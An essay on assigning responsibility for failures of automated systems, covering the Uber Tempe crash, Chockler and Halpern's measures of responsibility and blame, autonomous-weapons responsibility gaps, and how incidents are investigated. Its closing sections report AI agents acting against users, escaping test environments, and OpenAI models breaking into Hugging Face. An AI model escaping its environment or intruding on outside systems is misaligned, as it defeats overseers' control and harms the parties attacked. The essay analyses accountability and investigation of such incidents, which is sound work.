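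Evidence supported both arguments. A camera inside the car showed Vasquez looking down from about six seconds to about one second before the impact, and the NTSB found that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity. But the NTSB also found that Uber had switched off Volvo's collision warning and automatic braking without fully replacing them. The company had removed the second operator from its test cars, and it could review video of its drivers but rarely did. Fortune (2019) reports that Uber switched to one operator less than five months before the crash, and that the unit testing the cars had no separate safety division or formal safety plan.

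Even the camera footage didn't settle what had distracted Vasquez. Phone records showed that she was streaming a television programme, and the NTSB concluded that her personal phone had distracted her. Her lawyers said the programme was playing on a phone on the passenger seat while she looked at a messaging app for Uber employees on her work phone. If they were right, she still wasn't watching the road, but the distraction came from her employer.

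*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019), published before Vasquez was charged, opens with this crash. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a collision to protect the people inside. Elish argues that the person nearest to an automated system can similarly absorb the blame when it fails, even if they had little control over it, and that this protects the reputation of the technology and the people behind it.

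Her main historical example is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A relief valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level that mattered, so the operators inferred it from another tank, which stayed full throughout. They thought there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Early headlines blamed human error. The operators would also look incompetent in a log of their actions, unless it included the instrument readings that explain why they acted as they did.

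Vasquez only partly fits this pattern. The Three Mile Island operators were trying to do their job with bad information, whereas she wasn't watching the road, and watching would probably have helped. It seems fair to give her some of the blame. Elish's argument applies better to the difference between the two outcomes. The NTSB called prolonged distraction a typical effect of monitoring an automated system and said Uber had not done enough to counter it. Yet the only criminal conviction was of Vasquez, who had the least power to change how Uber tested its cars.

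### Measuring how much each fault mattered

Lawyers often test for cause by asking whether the harm would have happened "but for" a particular act. This works badly when there are several faults, because each person can say that somebody else's fault would have caused the harm anyway. Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, propose a measure that avoids this problem:

degree of responsibility = 1 ÷ (*k* + 1)

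Here *k* is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before this factor became decisive. Anything that isn't a cause scores 0. In an election won by 6 votes to 5, each winning vote was already decisive, so *k* is 0 and each winning voter scores 1. In an election won by 11 votes to 0, five other people would have to switch before any one vote became decisive, so *k* is 5 and each voter scores 1/6.

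Suppose the stray drone entered the restricted zone because a planner loaded an outdated boundary and a technician had switched off a separate check that would have caught the mistake. The drone would have stayed out if either person had done their job, so *k* is 0 for each fault and each scores 1.

Now suppose the operators received no alarm when the drone crossed the boundary, because one of them had muted the alarm and a software update had also disabled it. Either fault alone would have silenced the alarm, so the simple but-for test would count neither as a cause. Undoing one fault would have made a difference only if somebody had also undone the other, so *k* is 1 and each fault scores 1/2.

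In Tempe, Vasquez's inattention probably scores 1, because an attentive driver would probably have prevented the crash. The software's failure to recognise Herzberg also scores 1. According to Fortune, Uber told the NTSB that its later software would have identified her correctly and started braking more than four seconds before the impact. Herzberg's decision to cross there scores 1 too. The measure therefore can't explain why only one of the people and organisations involved was convicted of a crime.

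The scores also don't have to add up to 1, so a court can't use them directly to divide compensation, unlike the one-third share of responsibility that the jury assigned to Tesla in *Benavides*. In the 1/2 case, each person scores less only because somebody else was careless too, which seems a poor reason to treat either of them more leniently. Halpern's later paper, *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014), calls the measure naive and considers alternatives. One is 1/2 to the power of *k*, which would give each voter in the 11–0 election 1/32 instead of 1/6. Another gives some factors more weight than others, but somebody has to choose the weights.

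The result also depends on which events the analysis includes. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* points out that if a model of a forest fire has no variable for unattended campfires, a campfire can't be found to be a cause. An analysis of the Tempe crash that covered only the last six seconds would leave out Uber's decision to remove the second operator. Much of the argument in a real case will be about where the analysis should start, and a recorder that stores only the last few seconds can make an analysis of those seconds look complete.

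Accurate times matter too. If wind pushed the drone into the zone at 10:15:22, a planning error that would have taken it there at 10:15:30 did not cause the crossing. That error scores 0 but still needs fixing.

### Adding what people knew

Chockler and Halpern derive blame from responsibility by accounting for what a person believed before acting. They multiply the person's degree of responsibility in each situation the person thought possible by the probability the person gave that situation, then add up the results. In their example, ten marksmen fire at a prisoner, and only one rifle has a live bullet. The marksman with that rifle has a degree of responsibility of 1, and the others have 0. But if each marksman thought he had a one-in-ten chance of having the bullet, all ten have a degree of blame of 1/10.

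Suppose the officer who approved the stray drone's flight thought there was a 5% chance that the map was out of date, and approving the flight would cause a crossing only in that case. The officer's degree of blame is 0.05. But if a notice of the new boundary had been in the officer's inbox since the morning, a forum could decide to judge the officer by what they should have known. The degree of blame would then rise to 1, because anyone who had read the notice would have been certain of the crossing.

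A record can show when the notice arrived, whether the officer opened it and which map was on the screen at the time of approval. But nobody will have logged a probability of 5%, and the record can't establish whether a reasonable officer would have checked the inbox. Chockler and Halpern leave that to the court.

### When nobody knew or could have stopped it

In some cases, even a generous view of what people should have known may leave nobody to blame. Oimann (2023), in *The Responsibility Gap and LAWS*, a review of the debate on lethal autonomous weapons systems, traces the idea of a responsibility gap to the philosopher Andreas Matthias in 2004. Robert Sparrow applied it to weapons three years later. The argument runs as follows:

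1. It is unfair to hold people responsible for something that they could neither control nor foresee.
2. A system that learns and chooses its own actions may do things that its makers and operators could neither control nor foresee.
3. The system can't take the blame itself, because it has no consciousness and punishing it would be meaningless.
4. So sometimes nobody is responsible for serious harm.

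Oimann calls a case easy if someone programs a weapon to attack civilians, because they have used it as a tool for a crime. In a hard case, the weapon causes harm although nobody intended it or acted carelessly, which leaves a responsibility gap. She warns that people confuse this gap with the problem of many hands, in which so many people contributed that it is difficult to tell who is responsible. Better records can help show who did what, but they can't be used to identify a guilty person if there isn't one.

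Many lawyers reply that existing law already covers most cases. McDougall (2019), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Accountability*, examines how far international criminal law reaches:

- **Operators and commanders.** Prosecutors could probably convict an operator who gave the weapon unlawful targets. They would also have a good chance against a commander who sent a weapon known to be bad at identifying civilians into a crowded area, or who kept using it after an error became apparent.
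- **Makers.** A programmer who deliberately made the weapon attack civilians could be guilty even if the soldiers who used it knew nothing. Convicting a programmer of merely assisting a crime is much harder, partly because the programming is usually finished before the war begins.
- **States.** A state can be responsible for a breach of international law without anyone proving intent, so McDougall sees no special difficulty for autonomous weapons.

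The lawyers Charles Dunlap and Timothy McFarland go further and deny that there are any hard cases. In McDougall's summary, they argue that using a weapon whose attacks nobody can foresee or properly control is itself unlawful, so whoever deployed it is responsible. McDougall isn't convinced, because the law doesn't demand perfection from weapons and no amount of testing can cover every situation. She thinks an armed force could test a weapon thoroughly, deploy it lawfully and still see it kill civilians in a way nobody predicted. The Rome Statute, which governs the International Criminal Court, generally requires intent and knowledge for war crimes. The court has read this as awareness amounting to "virtual certainty", so recklessness isn't enough.

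Legislators could lower that standard. One proposal would hold the commander who authorised the deployment responsible for ignoring a substantial and unjustifiable risk. Another would make anyone who introduced such a weapon liable however careful they had been, which McDougall says would in effect ban it. But if everybody took proper care, nobody could be convicted of negligence, and convicting someone anyway would make them a scapegoat. She concludes that states first have to decide whether they can tolerate the remaining risk, and then who should answer for it.

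Her conclusion seems right for criminal law, but the gap is mainly in personal blame. Even when nobody deserves punishment, someone can still be required to pay compensation and explain what happened. For example, a state can compensate a family for an accident that no soldier could have prevented, and a minister can explain the accident to parliament.

### Whether a full record closes the gap

Suppose an armed drone kills three civilians, and everyone involved says that nobody could have foreseen it. A complete record might contain an engineer's warning from two months earlier that the image software mistook farm tools for rifles. It might also show that a commander read the warning and approved the mission anyway. With that evidence, it would be easy to decide who should answer for the deaths.

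The record might instead show that the engineers tested the software on 50,000 relevant images, found no such error and passed on every doubt they had. It might also show that the commander followed the rules and that nobody could have stopped the attack in the two seconds it took. A fuller record then makes the gap in responsibility clearer, because it removes the suspicion that somebody hid something. It can't change what people knew at the time or give an operator control that the designers never provided.

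Records do narrow the gap for the next incident. Once investigators have explained the first attack, a commander who uses the same software without a fix can't say that the error was unforeseeable. AI developers are already in this position. In May 2026, METR published a report on 44 incidents in which AI agents had acted against their users' intentions, some by escaping from test environments. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* notes that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all supplied information for the report. None of the four could credibly have called such an escape unimaginable in July, even if nobody had predicted the particular method.

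An organisation that keeps records without reading them may make its own position worse. Uber had video that could have shown whether its drivers were watching the road. According to The Decoder, OpenAI took at least a week after the agents' first problematic behaviour to realise that its own models had broken into Hugging Face. In both cases, a forum can ask why nobody looked at evidence the organisation already had. Because that risk gives organisations a reason to record less, the law should treat a failure to record as seriously as a failure to read.

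### Violations that prevented a worse harm

When a drone enters a restricted zone to avoid a helicopter, the drone's turn scores 1 for the crossing. That doesn't make the turn wrong. Chockler and Halpern deliberately leave intentions and alternative actions out of their definitions, and say that moral judgements need both. A forum that has the drone's record should ask:

- Was the danger real? If not, what made the software detect it?
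- Could the drone have avoided the danger without breaking the norm, in the time it had?
- Was the harm it prevented worse than the harm it risked?
- Did it leave the zone as soon as it could?
- Who allowed the danger to arise?

The last question is easy to miss. If a planner had routed the drone through a busy helicopter corridor, the planner may be to blame for making the turn necessary, even though the turn was right.

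The forum has to judge a false detection by a machine differently from one by a person. A human pilot who swerves because of a convincing illusion has a good excuse. If a drone swerves because its radar detects a helicopter that isn't there, the forum has to find out whether the people responsible for the radar knew how often it produced false detections and whether they maintained it properly.

When a drone breaks a rule to avoid hitting a helicopter, the forum judging the case has much better evidence of the violation than of the collision it prevented. Investigators may have to use the drone's stored sensor data and the helicopter's track to simulate what would have happened if the drone had obeyed. If the drone damaged a greenhouse while avoiding the helicopter, it may be fair for the operator to pay for the damage even though nobody did anything wrong, because the operator benefited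 from avoiding the collision and the greenhouse's owner did not.

Designers can make the same kind of argument about a general rule. Uber could say that its one-second delay prevented needless emergency braking, which can also injure people. The concern is legitimate, but a forum should ask how often false alarms occurred and why the car didn't at least warn the driver when the delay began. After the crash, Uber changed the software to brake hard even when braking could only make a collision less severe, and kept Volvo's safety systems available. These changes suggest that Uber had safer options.

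### Alerts that came too late

The Tempe log shows an alert 0.2 seconds before the impact and Vasquez braking 0.7 seconds after the impact. She braked 0.9 seconds after the alert, which is a quick reaction, but the car needed only 0.2 seconds to cover the last 3.6 metres. She had looked up before the alert sounded. Someone who read only those two entries might miss this and conclude that the car warned her and she failed to respond in time.

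A forum should therefore ask how much time the person had after an alert, what they could have done in that time, and whether the system could have warned them sooner with the data it had. The car had been tracking Herzberg for more than five seconds. The alert was late because of how Uber's engineers designed the software, so the failure to respond to it counts against them rather than Vasquez. The late alert doesn't excuse her earlier inattention, because her job was to watch the road without waiting for an alert.

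Operators who can veto a weapon's attacks may have the same problem. McDougall notes that the weapon may select and attack a target too quickly for the operator to intervene, and that the operator may have no information about the target except what the weapon provides. If the operator made no real decision, prosecutors can't prove the intent that a war crime requires. An organisation that gives someone a veto should have to show that a person could use it in practice, for example by timing operators in realistic exercises.

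### Investigating to learn and investigating to blame

The National Transportation Safety Board investigates accidents to prevent more of them, and doesn't assign fault or blame. US law forbids anyone to use its reports as evidence in civil lawsuits for damages. Witnesses therefore have less reason to hide their mistakes from its investigators, who can also trace causes back to decisions that broke no law.

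In Tempe, this approach produced more useful results than the prosecution of Vasquez, which fixed none of the problems with regulation, operator supervision or software. The NTSB recommended requiring companies that test automated cars to submit safety assessments to the federal regulator. It also recommended that Arizona require a plan for dealing with inattentive operators before allowing tests. Uber put a second operator back in its cars, began monitoring operators' attention in real time, and changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions when it reclassified the object.

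But an investigation that only seeks lessons can leave victims without a remedy and companies without consequences, so it isn't enough for accountability in Bovens's sense. It may not avoid blame entirely either. The NTSB named Vasquez's failure to watch the road as the probable cause and listed Uber's failings as contributing factors. NHPR reported that the NTSB had found her failure to be "the main cause". That ranking probably influenced how people saw the case, whatever the NTSB intended.

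Separate investigations can serve both safety and prosecution if they share only some of their evidence. Both need the recorder's data, which is the same whoever reads it. Statements made to safety investigators need more protection, because witnesses will say less next time if a prosecutor can quote them. The prosecutor would have to interview the witnesses separately, and they would have their usual legal rights.

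### Who should run the investigation

A company that investigates itself has the best access and the most expertise, but may avoid questions about its own management. In *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack* (thezvi, 2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz credited OpenAI's technical report on the Hugging Face attack with some good practical steps but found little self-reflection on the company's decisions and safety culture. He thought the outside researchers' report was far more revealing.

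Companies can still investigate themselves candidly, as Anthropic did when it corrected its first account of its own incidents. But outside scrutiny can help even before the outsiders read anything. For example, Anthropic found its January incident while collecting transcripts for METR.

The week after OpenAI disclosed the attack, METR described what a thorough investigation of an AI incident would need, as The Decoder reports. Its own staff then took part in the investigation at OpenAI, which fell well short of that list:

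| What METR asked for | What the investigators had at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| The ability to run every model involved | No access to the main model |
| Complete transcripts, or the environments needed to reconstruct incidents | Just over 90% of the relevant activity, by the third visit |
| Interviews with staff | Conversations with nine researchers |
| Searches of the training data for similar incidents | A scope that left out earlier message boards during training |
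| Weeks or months for a full investigation | Six days on the premises |

METR had also said that a shorter first investigation could establish basic facts for the public, and this one did. Wijk and colleagues present it as no more than that, calling it brief in the title and describing their work as an attempt to form an independent understanding.

Critics objected more to the terms of the investigation than to the report. They argued that three researchers were too few and that OpenAI had excluded the most important question, how the behaviour arose. Some denied that the investigation was independent, because OpenAI could remove passages, paid for the computing and could decline to invite the same people again. In OpenAI's defence, it let the researchers return twice when they had too little evidence, and few companies have let outsiders see so much after an incident. But the critics have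 a point about the arrangement. The researchers worried about discouraging other companies from giving access, and an investigator with a legal right to it would have had less reason to worry.

The NTSB also relied on the company it was investigating, since Uber supplied the log and played it back. But the NTSB gets its mandate from Congress, so Uber could not limit it to seven questions or decide whether it could investigate again. An equivalent body for AI incidents would need the power to choose its own questions, obtain transcripts, interview staff, and run the models involved. Until one exists, companies could at least agree on terms with an outside investigator before an incident, when neither side knows which facts will be embarrassing.
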